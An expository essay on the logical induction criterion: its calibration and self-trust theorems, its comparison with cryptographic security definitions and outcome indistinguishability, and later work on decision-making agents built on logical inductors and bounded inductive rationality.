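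The proof combines many traders. The kth spends at most $1 on k + 1 shares, each costing less than 1/(k + 1) dollars, so it can gain at least k dollars in some plausible world. None of these traders exploits the market alone. The proof therefore selects traders 2, 8, 24 and so on, where the jth one selected is trader number j · 2ʲ, and scales its trades down by a factor of 2ʲ. Together, the selected traders can lose at most a dollar, but the jth can gain at least j dollars, so their combined possible gains have no limit.

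### Solomonoff's predictor and new axioms

Because a logical inductor keeps an open mind about undecided sentences, it can also predict ordinary observations. Suppose the language contains symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … about which the axioms say nothing, and each stands for one bit of some stream of data. The limiting prices then assign a probability P∞(σ) to the data beginning with any given string of bits σ. The universal semimeasure M, the ideal predictor from Solomonoff's theory, also gives every string a weight, with more for strings that short programs produce. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

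P∞(σ) ≥ C · M(σ)

for some positive constant C and every finite string σ. A logical inductor in the limit therefore never does worse than Solomonoff's predictor by more than a constant factor. The reverse is false, since the limiting prices give positive probability to the complete, consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, and M gives them zero. This comparison, however, is between two predictors that no program can compute. It implies nothing about how well the daily prices predict the next bit.

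One can also add an axiom ψ to a logical inductor by conditioning on it, which means replacing each price Pₙ(φ) with Pₙ(φ and ψ)/Pₙ(ψ). On some days this ratio can exceed 100%. If "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents and ψ costs one cent, for example, it is 1,200%. The definition therefore caps the result at 100%. The new prices still form a logical inductor for the old axioms together with ψ, if these are consistent.

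Suppose the conditional price of φ given ψ is 40 cents. A trader in the original market can make the same bet by buying one share of "φ and ψ" and selling 0.4 shares of ψ. The sale exactly pays for the purchase. If ψ is true, the trader gains 60 cents when φ is true and loses 40 cents when φ is false. If ψ is false, the trader neither gains nor loses. A trader that could exploit the conditional prices could therefore exploit the original market too.

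### Calibration

Garrabrant and colleagues derive calibration from a more general theorem about bias. The theorem covers any sequence of sentences that an efficient program can list and that the axioms either prove or refute, with any permitted weighting. The market's bias on these sentences is the weighted average of Pᵢ(φᵢ) − tᵢ, the price minus the truth value. This bias keeps returning to values as close to zero as one likes, and if it converges, it converges to zero.

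For calibration, one chooses a weighting that selects the days when the price is between 29 and 31 cents. If there are infinitely many such days and the fraction of true sentences on those days converges, the limit is between 29% and 31%.

The proof is by contradiction. If the sentences were underpriced on average by a fixed amount from some day on, a trader could spread a dollar of bets over many of them and be sure of a fixed percentage profit once the deductive process had settled them all. A series of such traders, each starting later than the last, could repeat this forever, but an earlier lemma in the paper shows that no logical inductor allows it.

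Calibration by itself is a rather weak property, because a forecaster whose 80% claims come true too rarely can cheat by giving 80% to a few things she is sure of. The theorem about bias makes this harder, since a weighting that picked out those claims would reveal the bias. But when the frequency of truth never settles, as with the coins, the theorem guarantees only that the market looks unbiased from time to time, and its record can be badly biased in between. The bias is sure to converge to zero if the weighting picks out sentences far enough apart that a program can find out whether each one is true before the market prices the next.

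### Beliefs about present prices

A program computes the market's prices, so sentences in the formal language can refer to them, such as "the price of φₙ on day n is between 60 and 80 cents". The deductive process can prove or disprove such a sentence by running the market's program, but perhaps not until long after day n.

A trader doesn't have to wait. Its formulas can refer to the current prices, so it can buy this sentence whenever the price of φₙ is well inside the interval and sell it whenever the price is well outside. The market therefore learns to give the right answer on the day itself. In the precise version, one chooses margins δₙ that shrink to zero. There are then errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that

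- if the price of φₙ is inside the interval by more than δₙ, the sentence about it costs more than 1 − εₙ;
- if the price of φₙ is outside the interval by more than δₙ, the sentence about it costs less than εₙ.

The theorem guarantees nothing when the price is within δₙ of either end of the interval. This gap makes accurate self-knowledge compatible with sentences about their own prices. The price of a sentence that amounts to "my price today is below 50 cents" ends up close enough to 50 cents to stay in the gap.

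### Self-trust

A detective who is certain that tomorrow's evidence will convince her of Miss Scarlet's guilt should already believe that Miss Scarlet is guilty. Garrabrant and colleagues use this example to explain how a classical Bayesian's present beliefs relate to her future ones. A logical inductor has a similar property because a trader could otherwise profit from a predictable price rise by buying the sentence today and selling it after the rise, whether or not the sentence was true.

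To state this, one needs the market's expected value for an unknown quantity X between 0 and 1. On day n, this is the average of the prices of the n sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n", "X > 2/n" and so on up to "X > (n − 1)/n", and the paper writes it Eₙ(X). One also needs a later day f(n), which a program must be able to work out in time polynomial in f(n) itself. The market's price for φₙ today then approaches its expectation of the price on day f(n):

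Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ)) → 0.

The self-trust theorem goes further and considers what the market believes today on the supposition that its later price will be high. Let [φₙ] stand for the quantity that is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false, and let I stand for Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ), the continuous indicator that the later price will be above pₙ. Then

Eₙ([φₙ] · I) ≳ pₙ · Eₙ(I),

where ≳ means that the left side may fall short of the right, but only by an amount that shrinks to zero. Dividing both sides by Eₙ(I) gives the rough reading: the probability of φ, given that I will later believe it above p, is at least about p. For example, a market that now charges 30 cents for φₙ will give it a probability of at least about 95% on the supposition that its price will later be above 95 cents.

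The proof first shows that the inequality approximately holds among the market's expectations on day f(n), because the market has accurate beliefs about its own prices that day. By another theorem, if the market's prices will satisfy such a relation later, they must nearly satisfy it on day n. Otherwise a trader could buy the underpriced combination on day n and resell it on day f(n).

The theorem would be false for sentences about their own future price if it used an ordinary true-or-false condition, "the later price is at least p". Let φₙ amount to "my price on day f(n) will be below 50 cents", and let p be 50 cents. φₙ is false whenever the later price is at least 50 cents, so the left side of the inequality would be close to zero. By the result on paradoxical sentences, the later price will be very close to 50 cents, so today's price for φₙ is also about 50 cents. The market therefore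 gives a probability of about one half to the later price being 50 cents or more. The right side would be about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the inequality would fail by a wide margin.

The continuous indicator avoids this. Even if the later price is above 50 cents, it is above by so little that the indicator is almost zero, so both sides are close to zero and the inequality holds. A logical inductor can thus recognize that its future self will be wrong if the price is 50 cents or more, while still trusting it on conditions that do not depend on such small differences.

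This is a theorem about trust and does not show that the later belief will be correct. If the probability of the supposition itself shrinks to zero, both sides of the inequality do too, and the inequality does not usefully constrain the conditional probability. The later prices in the formula are the ones the market's program would compute, so the theorem doesn't cover a reasoner who suspects that somebody will tamper with the program.

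### Whether the number of consequences is evidence

In their 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues give an intuitive argument for expecting all these results. If any polynomial-time method finds a pattern in logic that the prices never come to reflect, a trader can use that method to exploit the market. They therefore count the variety of the theorems in the criterion's favour.

This argument has some merit. The criterion mentions only bets and possible winnings, and it would be surprising if a badly chosen condition on bets also gave a reasoner sensible frequencies, coherent limits and accurate beliefs about itself. A reasoner that meets the criterion also learns both logical relations and frequencies, which MIRI's earlier methods could learn only separately.

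But the earlier objection still applies, since the list comes from "Logical Induction" itself. Almost any definition has many consequences, and publishing only the welcome ones can make it look good. The theorems also overlap even more than the list does. The results about consistency are one-line applications of provability induction, which is a special case of the theorem on frequencies. And the criterion has consequences that nobody would want, such as allowing every price to be set to zero on day 23.

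However, some of the requirements on the list are older than the criterion, so they were not drawn up to suit it. "Logical Induction" credits Savage in 1967 and Eells in 1990 with requirements that logical inductors meet, and its authors published inductive coherence before they had the criterion. The objection has more force against the formal versions they chose. Their version of calibration requires only that a frequency return to the right value from time to time, and their version of self-trust is an inequality with a continuous indicator and a vanishing error. A trader that can wait indefinitely can enforce both. No trader can force a market to reach a good price by a particular day, or to spend its effort on the questions that matter, and the criterion implies neither. The theorems are therefore good evidence that the criterion identifies mistakes a reasoner should not go on making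 indefinitely, but much weaker evidence that it describes good reasoning at any particular time.

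## How the criterion compares with definitions in cryptography

Cryptographers also use definitions that cover only what happens eventually. An adversary's advantage is negligible if it becomes small enough once the key is long enough, but the definition does not specify how long the key must be. Yet people use encryption every day, while nobody uses a logical inductor. Part of the reason is that the two definitions, despite their similar form, differ in what they allow the defender to do and in what they guarantee.

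Garrabrant and colleagues probably did not borrow the idea from cryptography. They name Dutch book arguments as a key inspiration and also credit Scott Aaronson's 2013 essay on complexity theory and philosophy, but they do not trace the idea to cryptography. Cryptographers had nevertheless made much the same change forty years earlier. Pavlovic, in *Gaming Security by Obscurity*, recounts that Claude Shannon wanted codes to be secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power, and that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman replaced this attacker with one whose computing power is limited. Logical induction similarly replaces de Finetti's bookmaker, who knows every logical truth, with an efficient trader.

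### The same form

| | Encryption game | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | An encryption scheme | A market |
| Adversary | Any algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the key length | Any trader whose orders a program can write in time polynomial in the day number |
| How the adversary wins | It picks the right message noticeably more than half the time | It has possible gains without limit, from limited possible losses |
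| What the definition forgives | A chance of failure that shrinks fast as keys get longer | Any finite total of losses |
| What the security proof rests on | A problem that cryptographers assume is hard | Nothing unproved |

The logical induction criterion and the definition of secure encryption each make a claim about every efficient adversary and have a single winning condition. The properties people want aren't written into either definition but follow from it by reduction. Dodis and Ruhl showed that an eavesdropper who learns a fact about a message can be used to win the encryption game. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if a market keeps pricing three mutually exclusive claims at a total of $1.10, some trader can profit from it.

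The proofs that something meets each definition also both begin by supposing that an adversary wins. In the proof for Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, this contradicts an unproven assumption about squares and non-squares. The proof for LIA needs no such assumption, because a win would contradict the limit that MarketMaker puts on TradingFirm's gains.

Pavlovic also quotes Shannon's maxim that "the enemy knows the system", meaning that a code should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. A trader may likewise contain LIA's whole program. But LIA reads each day's orders before it sets prices, whereas an encryption scheme can't inspect the attack and then choose a ciphertext to defeat it.

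### How much computing the defender may do

In cryptography, the defender uses less computation than the adversaries it must withstand. Encryption has to be quick, so a scheme might take k² steps for a key of length k, but the definition requires security against adversaries that take k¹⁰ or k¹⁰⁰ steps. Such a scheme needs a problem that is easy for someone who has the secret key and hard for everyone else. Most cryptography relies on unproved assumptions that such problems exist. Proving public-key encryption secure without these assumptions would also prove that P differs from NP, which means that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

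LIA runs every trader that has joined so far and then does a long search of its own, so it eventually uses more computation than any one of them. If every problem with easily checked solutions turned out to be easy to solve, public-key encryption would no longer be secure, but LIA would still be a logical inductor.

Every logical inductor for arithmetic has this advantage, not only LIA, because none can set its prices in polynomial time. If one did, an efficient trader could run the market's program in advance and bet on sentences about their own prices, as the trader with unlimited time did earlier. The continuity requirement would not stop this trader, because its order would be a fixed number that doesn't depend on the price. Anything that meets the criterion must therefore be too slow for its adversaries to simulate, whereas an encryption scheme that slow would be useless.

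Some claims about what a logical inductor believes depend on hardness assumptions. For remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to ten cents only if those digits are hard to predict, though the market meets the criterion either way. Hardness protects the defender in encryption, whereas for a logical inductor it is a fact about mathematics that the prices should reflect.

### One endless run

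The encryption game is played separately for each key length, with fresh random keys and a coin toss. A user who wants more security can pick a longer key without first using the shorter ones. Logical induction is a single game that never ends. The day number determines how much computing time the traders get, as the key length does for an adversary, but it also counts the moves. The game can't start on day one million, because that day's prices depend on all the earlier trading. LIA is also deterministic, so the criterion uses a running total of gains and losses rather than a probability of failure.

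Both definitions allow any finite number of failures. A scheme that sends messages unencrypted whenever the key is shorter than a million bits can still satisfy the asymptotic definition of security. Similarly, a market that is a logical inductor remains one after its prices are changed on finitely many days, a theorem called *closure under finite perturbations*.

To see why, suppose that two markets agree from day 100 onwards and that some trader exploits the first. A second trader can exploit the other market by doing nothing for 99 days and then placing the first trader's orders. Those orders may depend on the first market's prices from the first 99 days, so the second trader has those prices built in as constants. (In a market like LIA this list is finite, because only finitely many sentences have a price above zero on any day.) The two traders' net worths differ only by the results of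 the first trader's first 99 days of trading, which are limited. Since the first trader's possible gains are unlimited and its possible losses limited, the same is true of the second trader.

In Garrabrant and colleagues' example, an inductor may therefore suddenly become certain that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four, as long as it recovers. It also follows that a finite record of prices alone can never show that a market fails the criterion. Whatever the prices were for the first billion days, some logical inductor has exactly that history, since one can take LIA and overwrite its first billion days.

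Cryptographers avoid the corresponding problem by putting numbers into their reductions. They calculate how long an attack would take to solve the hard problem and how often it would succeed, rather than showing only that an efficient attack gives an efficient solution. In practice they fix the key length and ask for security against, say, any attacker who performs at most 2¹²⁸ operations. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would need about ten trillion years to perform that many. The guarantee applies to a particular key on a particular day, though it still depends on the hardness assumption.

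Logical induction can have no general table of this kind, because no program can compute deadlines for the prices of theorems. As the earlier proof showed, such a program could be used to tell theorems from non-theorems. It would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no program can do. To find out whether a program q halts, one would test whether "q halts" is a theorem of Peano arithmetic. Peano arithmetic proves this sentence if q halts, because one can write out the steps, and does not prove it if q runs forever (assuming it proves only truths). Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long an inductor takes to run and how quickly its prices converge, but leave this as an open problem.

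LIA has some concrete guarantees that the criterion lacks, because its construction limits what each trader can win. A trader whose limit is $768, and which makes ten cents from each mistake it finds, can find fewer than 7,680 mistakes. This bound, of a kind familiar from machine learning, limits the number of mistakes but not when they occur.

### Does the choice of polynomial time matter?

Garrabrant and colleagues say they chose polynomial time partly because it has convenient closure properties. For example, a trader that runs another efficient trader as a subroutine is still efficient. Cryptographers like polynomial time for the same reason, since their reductions run adversaries as subroutines.

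The choice of complexity class for traders matters less than one might expect. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* proves that an ordinary logical inductor, read only on days numbered 2^(2ⁿ) (4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on), is a market that no exponential-time trader can exploit, provided the deductive process is read on the same days.

For the proof, suppose that an exponential-time trader exploits this sparse market. Its nth order takes at most c · 2^(nᶜ) steps to compute, for some constant c. An ordinary trader can copy it by placing that order on day 2^(2ⁿ), when it has enough time to compute it, and doing nothing on the days between. If c is 3, the tenth order takes at most 3 · 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, and the copy places it on day 2¹⁰²⁴. For larger c, the copy may need a bigger polynomial to cover the early orders, but 2ⁿ eventually outgrows every power of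 n. The copy's possible losses remain limited because its holdings stay the same between orders and new proofs can only remove plausible worlds. The copy would thus be a polynomial-time trader that exploits the original market, which is impossible.

The same argument works for other time limits if slower traders trade on sparser days. A logical inductor therefore also learns patterns that take exponential time to write down, but much more slowly. The choice of polynomial time affects how many days the market takes to learn a pattern more than which patterns it can learn. This supports the post's description of the choice as "rather arbitrary", though the speed matters to anyone waiting for an answer.

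The converse of the theorem is false. A market may resist exponential-time traders on the sparse days but have absurd prices on all the others, in which case its prices may not converge.

One could use the same approach in encryption, with keys of length 2^(2ⁿ) against adversaries that take exponential time in n. But then the sender would have to handle those keys too. Logical induction avoids this problem only because its definition doesn't limit the market's own running time.

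### Beliefs that the criterion rejects, and beliefs that it allows

Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, devised the trader that exploits any reasoner whose coherent beliefs never change. In *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, Appel finds it "extremely weird" that the beliefs a logical inductor approaches in the limit would themselves fail the criterion, and suggests that the criterion is too strong. It seems to require both that no trader can make a profit that is safe in every plausible world and that the market never severely underprices anything. Unchanging beliefs violate the second requirement.

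Appel proposes two ways to relax the criterion. The first ignores gains that occur only in a set of worlds with probability zero. The world in which Appel's trader gets rich has no finite description. If a program could list its facts, a logical inductor in the limit would give those facts, taken together, a probability above some fixed positive number, and the trader could not keep finding cheaper shares. It may be unreasonable to demand protection in a world that nobody could describe. The second proposal counts a trader as exploiting the market only if its net worth grows towards infinity and stays high. Appel's trader fails this test because, even in the world where it does best, it is a dollar down most of the time, with an occasional enormous spike.

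A reply to the post corrects one step and doubts the second proposal. Appel had built the endless list of undecided statements from claims that various theories are consistent, but these claims are not independent. If Peano arithmetic plus the claim of its own consistency is consistent, then so is Peano arithmetic. Sentences that refer to themselves can replace these claims. Against the second proposal, the reply sketches a trader that buys shares in φ₁, then in "φ₁ and φ₂", then in "φ₁ and φ₂ and φ₃", choosing each new sentence so that a share in the nth combination costs at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The trader spends 2⁻ⁿ dollars on the nth combination, which buys at least one share, so it never spends more than a dollar in total. If all the sentences are true, every share pays a dollar and the gains grow steadily instead of in spikes, so unchanging beliefs would still fail.

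Another researcher has since described, from memory, an unpublished weaker criterion that some unchanging beliefs satisfy. Any single method that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process apparently also meets the original one, and these general methods are the interesting ones. *what are universal inductors again* describes a logical inductor over infinite bit strings that can serve any theory. A program translates bits into sentences of the theory, and one conditions on the bits that stand for proved theorems. If the recollection is right, the only methods the weaker criterion adds are tailored to a particular deductive process and may have the answers built in. Appel's result then looks like an oddity of the definition rather than a serious flaw.

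The average of two logical inductors can also fail the criterion, as *the set of logical inductors is not convex* shows. Let φₙ be a sentence about its own price in one inductor, where that price tends to 50 cents. Another inductor can learn whether φₙ is true, so its price tends to a dollar when φₙ is true and to zero when it is false. The average of the two prices is then close to 75 cents when φₙ is true and 25 cents when it is false. A trader can buy at 75 cents and sell at 25, making about 25 cents each time. By contrast, a sender who tosses a coin to choose between two secure encryption schemes is still secure, because an adversary's advantage is at most the average of its advantages against each scheme.

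On undecided sentences, by contrast, the criterion is very permissive. Someone who wants an inductor whose belief in an undecided sentence φ tends to 99% can add a trader to TradingFirm that buys 0.99 − p shares of φ when the price is p, and sells when this number is negative. MarketMaker still keeps the whole firm's gains below $1, and the other traders can lose at most $2, so the new trader can never be more than $3 ahead. The price must converge to 99 cents, because otherwise the trader would pass that limit either in the worlds where φ is true or in those where it is false.

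The new trader has no budget, but its losses are still limited. Someone who was 99% sure of φ would never expect one of its trades to lose money, so its average result, weighted 99% for φ being true and 1% for φ being false, is never negative. Since it can gain at most $3 if φ is true, it can lose at most 99 times as much, or $297, if φ is false. The firm's losses therefore remain limited, and the proof that no efficient trader exploits the market still works.

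The same method can fix the limiting probabilities of any finite set of undecided alternatives at any positive fractions that add up to one. Two logical inductors may assign limiting probabilities of 1% and 99% to the same undecided sentence, and the criterion gives no reason to prefer either. This freedom has limits. For instance, no inductor assigns a limiting probability close to 1 to a whole infinite string of bits if no program can approach that string by endlessly revising its guesses.

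### Outcome indistinguishability

Computer scientists have also applied the cryptographic idea directly to prediction. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) ask what it could mean for a patient to have a 70% chance of surviving five years, when that patient will live through those years only once. A predictor p gives each individual i a probability p(i) of surviving. Tossing a coin for each individual that lands on "survives" with probability p(i) produces made-up outcomes. They call the predictor good if no algorithm in a chosen class can tell these outcomes from the real ones.

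Formally, choose an individual i at random. Let o* be the real outcome and o the made-up one. The predictor satisfies *outcome indistinguishability* for a class of algorithms, called distinguishers, and an error ε if every distinguisher A in the class satisfies

|Pr[A(i, o*; p) = 1] − Pr[A(i, o; p) = 1]| ≤ ε.

Suppose that half of all patients are under 50, and that 90% of these survive, compared with 50% of the older ones. A predictor that gives everyone a 70% chance of survival gets the overall rate right. But a distinguisher that outputs 1 when the patient is under 50 and survived does so for 45% of the real cases and 35% of the made-up ones. The difference is 0.1, so if this distinguisher is in the class, the predictor fails for any smaller ε.

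Dwork and colleagues define four levels, depending on what the distinguishers may see:

- only the individuals and their outcomes;
- the predictions for those individuals as well;
- the predictor's answers about any other individuals they ask about;
- the predictor's code.

The second level is roughly equivalent to *multi-calibration*. Multi-calibration requires, for example, that about 30% of the people given a probability of 30% have the outcome, both overall and within every group in some large collection of groups.

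Real outcomes may be determined in advance, as the digits of π are. Dwork and colleagues consider a case in which half the individuals are certain to have the outcome and half are certain not to, but no efficient observer can tell the groups apart. A predictor that gives everyone a 50% chance then passes their test. A logical inductor has the same justification for assigning probability one-tenth to each possible value of a remote digit of π. Garrabrant and colleagues briefly suggest a variant of their framework that is even closer to Dwork and colleagues' definition. In this variant, traders never see the prices and instead see "true" or "false" drawn at random with the market's probabilities.

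Like LIA, these predictors exist without any hardness assumption, because they may be larger than the distinguishers they have to satisfy. If each distinguisher is a circuit with s components and the allowed error is ε, some predictor with on the order of s/ε² components passes at the first two levels, however complicated the real process is. For an error of 1%, that is about 10,000 times the size of a distinguisher, up to a constant factor. At the third level, if distinguishers may make q queries, the bound rises to s · q^(O(1/ε²)), so for an error of 10% the exponent is on the order of 100. Dwork and colleagues also prove, under plausible hardness assumptions, that at the top two levels the computation required cannot be polynomial in both 1/ε and the size of the distinguishers. They conclude that auditors of risk-scoring software should be able to query it freely, not just read its past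 predictions.

The definition concerns probabilities over a whole population, but a finite sample can refute a predictor. Among 1,000 patients, the distinguisher in the example would output 1 about 450 times on real outcomes and 350 times on made-up ones. Such counts typically vary by about 15 by chance, so the predictor's failure would be obvious. No amount of data could refute a market's claim to be a logical inductor. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) studies the separate question of how many examples one needs to learn a good predictor.

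These firmer guarantees cover much less. Outcome indistinguishability assumes that individuals come at random from a fixed population, and it evaluates answers to one kind of question about them. Mathematical conjectures do not come from a population in any obvious way. A logical inductor also prices every sentence of a language, including sentences about its own prices, and learns how the sentences constrain one another. In the medical example, the predictor's output doesn't affect who survives, so Dwork and colleagues don't need anything like the continuity rule. Their definition is clearly more useful to a forecaster with a steady supply of similar cases, but neither definition promises much help to a mathematician wondering about a single conjecture.

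### Competence and safety

A definition of secure encryption rules out one specific harm that users fear, an eavesdropper learning about their messages. The technology can still do harm in other ways, since criminals can use it too.

The logical induction criterion rules out unlimited winnings for a trader, an outcome nobody has reason to fear. Garrabrant and colleagues describe each trader as contributing a small piece of logical knowledge to the market, which improves as the traders take its money, so the traders are not really enemies. The criterion describes a kind of competence, which is useful for both good and bad purposes. It does not specify what an agent wants or what it will do with accurate beliefs.

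Suppose a program can quickly write down a list of ever-larger numbers, and a logical inductor prices the claim, for each number, that its smallest prime factor ends in a 3. If there is a fast way to factor these numbers, some efficient trader uses it, and the prices must approach 1 for the true claims and 0 for the false ones. Fast factoring would also break RSA encryption. A logical inductor thus learns whatever efficient methods an attacker could use, so it would have the adversary's role in the encryption game.

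A definition can have an adversarial form without being about safety. Outcome indistinguishability comes directly from cryptography, but like the logical induction criterion it describes competence, since an insurer could use an excellent predictor of survival to turn away the sick. Garrabrant and colleagues claim only an indirect benefit for safety. They hope reliable systems will be easier to build if engineers can relate practical shortcuts to an ideal method that behaves well in theory. That hope is reasonable, but it depends on a connection between the ideal and the shortcuts that the criterion does not provide, since it sets no limit on running time and no deadline for any belief.

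## Later work on agents that decide and trust their future beliefs

A logical inductor sets prices but doesn't make decisions. The obvious way to build an agent around one is to use the market's prices to calculate the expected reward of each action, conditional on the agent taking it, and have the agent take the action with the highest expected reward. Garrabrant (2017) showed in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that such an agent can keep choosing $5 over $10 forever.

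### Bets about actions that the agent never takes

Garrabrant's agent faces the same choice every day and receives whichever sum it takes. The market it consults is like LIA, except that one trader starts with most of the money. This trader bets that the agent will receive $5 if it takes the $5, and nothing if it takes the $10. The agent compares the two figures and takes the $5. The first bet is correct and the second is void because the agent did not take the $10, so the trader loses nothing and can place the same bets the next day.

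A rival trader that values the $10 correctly can't profit from doing so, because its bets on the $10 are also void. The market therefore meets the criterion even though its conditional expectation is badly wrong and never improves. Other logical inductors would lead the agent to take the $10, but the criterion doesn't guarantee this.

Sam Eisenstat replied that this particular mistake is avoidable, because one can prove in advance what each action pays. A market that priced proved sentences at a dollar and kept its prices consistent with "and", "or" and "not" would get the answer right. But he noted that people want logical inductors for decisions where no such proof is available in time. Another reader suggested having the market give every action at least a small probability. Eisenstat answered that the rich trader doesn't lose money unless the agent sometimes actually takes the $10, so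 a small probability alone isn't enough.

The agent is a program, so what it does is a fact of arithmetic. If it takes the $5, then "what would I get if I took the $10?" is a question about what would follow from a mathematical falsehood, which philosophers call a *counterpossible* question. "What if Fermat's last theorem were false?" is another. That question had a sensible answer before Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, because Ken Ribet had shown in 1986 that a counterexample to Fermat would also refute the modularity conjecture, a claim about elliptic curves. In a market that included Ribet's result but not yet a proof of Fermat's theorem, the theorem was still false in some plausible worlds, and a bet on what else was false there could pay. Wiles's proof removed those worlds. Every later bet conditional on the theorem being false is void, and the conditional probability becomes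 one price near zero divided by another, a ratio the criterion hardly constrains.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein had already named *logical counterfactuals*, an account of what would follow if a program returned a different output, as a promising direction. Functional decision theory, which also came out of agent foundations, depends on such an account, but logical induction did not supply one. In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen tried to have agents learn what would follow, roughly by working out what similar agents did and what various traders had predicted. The scheme needs an actual logical inductor because it uses the traders' predictions.

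### Exploration and commitment

The simplest remedy is to make the agent try every action occasionally. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes any action to which the market gives a probability below some small threshold, say 1%, and otherwise takes the action that looks best. Whether the sentence "The agent takes the $5" is true then depends on the probability the market gives it. The agent takes the $5 on at most about 1% of days, in a pattern that no efficient trader can predict, and learns to take the $10 on the rest.

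This is dangerous if one of the actions is disastrous. The agent can also learn the wrong lesson, because an action may have different consequences when taken as an experiment. Suppose the agent also receives a bonus of $100 times the probability that the market gives to its taking the $5. An agent that almost always takes the $5 earns about $104 a day, and one that almost always takes the $10 earns about $11. But the market can't predict which days are experiments, so on those days the bonus is the same whatever the agent does, and the $10 looks $5 better. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 and earns about $11 a day.

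This is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a closed box with money only if it expects the player to leave a smaller sum in an open one. The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An opponent that tries to imitate the agent does not anticipate a random defection, so defecting gives the agent a higher payoff and it learns to defect.

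A more powerful predictor would foresee the experiments and remove this difficulty, but Garrabrant's second obstacle would remain. Suppose that each day a fair coin sets a bit that the agent knows and the predictor does not. Only if the bit is 1, the agent receives a bonus of $100 times the predictor's probability that it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. The best policy is to take the $10 on a 1 and the $5 on a 0, which earns $110 and $5 respectively, or $57.50 on average. But an agent that knows the bit is 0 has no bonus to gain, so it takes the $10. When the bit is 1, it can't change what it would have done on a 0. Experiments aside, it earns $10 a day.

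Garrabrant compares this to poker, where a player who plays each hand according to its strength reveals their cards. An agent that didn't yet know the bit would want to commit to the better policy, and so to replace its way of making decisions.

*Updateless decision theory* deals with this by choosing a whole policy using the beliefs the agent had before it observed anything. A Bayesian can always go back to those beliefs, but a logical inductor has nothing comparable, because its later prices come from trading and not from conditioning an original set of probabilities on evidence. Garrabrant states both obstacles for logical inductors but believes they are more general. The second in particular seems to affect any reasoner that learns by thinking.

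### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, proposed a separate criterion for choices. Their agent faces a sequence of decision problems, each a finite list of options. On round t it picks an option and estimates the reward as eₜ, then receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define what rewards the other options would have given. It uses *hypotheses* instead of traders. A hypothesis is an efficient program that outputs a recommended option and a promised reward hₜ on every round.

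The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

1. It does not overestimate. The average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T rounds may exceed zero only by an amount that vanishes as T grows.
2. It covers every hypothesis. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate on infinitely many rounds, the agent must test it by following its recommendation. Its record, which is the sum of rₜ − hₜ over those tests, must tend to minus infinity on the rounds where the agent rejects it.

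A hypothesis that predicts a higher reward than the agent expects is like a trader that buys underpriced shares. But a bet on an action is void if the agent doesn't take that action, whereas the agent has to respond to a high prediction, either by raising its own estimate or by trying the option until the hypothesis is discredited. For example, the hypothesis "take the $10 and expect $10" is right every time the agent tests it, so its record never falls and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate must therefore be $10, and since the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must tend to $10.

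The promises are needed because the simpler rule of following whichever policy has earned the most reward can go wrong. Suppose the agent receives whatever number it picks from a list. One policy picks the largest number, and another picks the smallest number above one half, if there is one. If the agent tests the first policy mainly on lists of small numbers, the second will look better. A hypothesis that recommends the largest number and promises exactly that number avoids this bias.

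As an example with logical uncertainty, suppose the agent must choose each round between a sure payment and a bet that pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π in dollars. The sure payment alternates between 40 and 60 cents. The first condition alone requires very little, since the agent could always take the bet and alternately estimate zero and a dollar. But "take the sure payment and promise that amount" always keeps its promise, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least the sure payment. If the digits are unpredictable, "take the bet and promise 49 cents" gains about a cent per test, so the estimate must also be at least 49 cents, and by the same argument at least 49.9. In the limit, the estimates alternate between at least 50 and at least 60 cents, so the agent must earn an average of 55. Always betting or always taking the sure payment earns an average of only 50. The agent therefore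 has to bet when the sure payment is 40 cents and decline the bet when it is 60, on all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

Oesterheld and colleagues also consider an offer that defeats a logically omniscient agent. One option pays 50 cents. The other pays a dollar if the agent's program chooses the first option, and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew every logical truth would know its own choice and then prefer the other option. A BRIA learns to take the 50 cents, because the other option has paid nothing whenever the BRIA chose it.

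An auction produces a BRIA for any class of hypotheses that a program can list. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids its promise or its wealth, whichever is smaller. The highest bid becomes the agent's estimate, and the agent follows that bidder's recommendation. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, such as 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis number i on each round n after the ith.

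The bidders can never go into debt, so the agent's total overestimate is at most the total allowance. That allowance is less than 24 over the first million rounds, and it grows so slowly that the average overestimate per round goes to zero. Coverage holds because each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit. If the agent still rejects a hypothesis's promises, the hypothesis must be poor, which means it lost all that money in tests.

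This construction requires much less computation than LIA because it doesn't search for a fixed point. If the hypotheses can take time proportional to some function g(t), the agent needs more time than that only by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. Except in trivial cases, time proportional to g(t) is not enough for the agent. A hypothesis could then run the agent's own program, recommend an option the agent was not going to choose, and promise the maximum reward, so the agent would keep rejecting the hypothesis without ever testing it.

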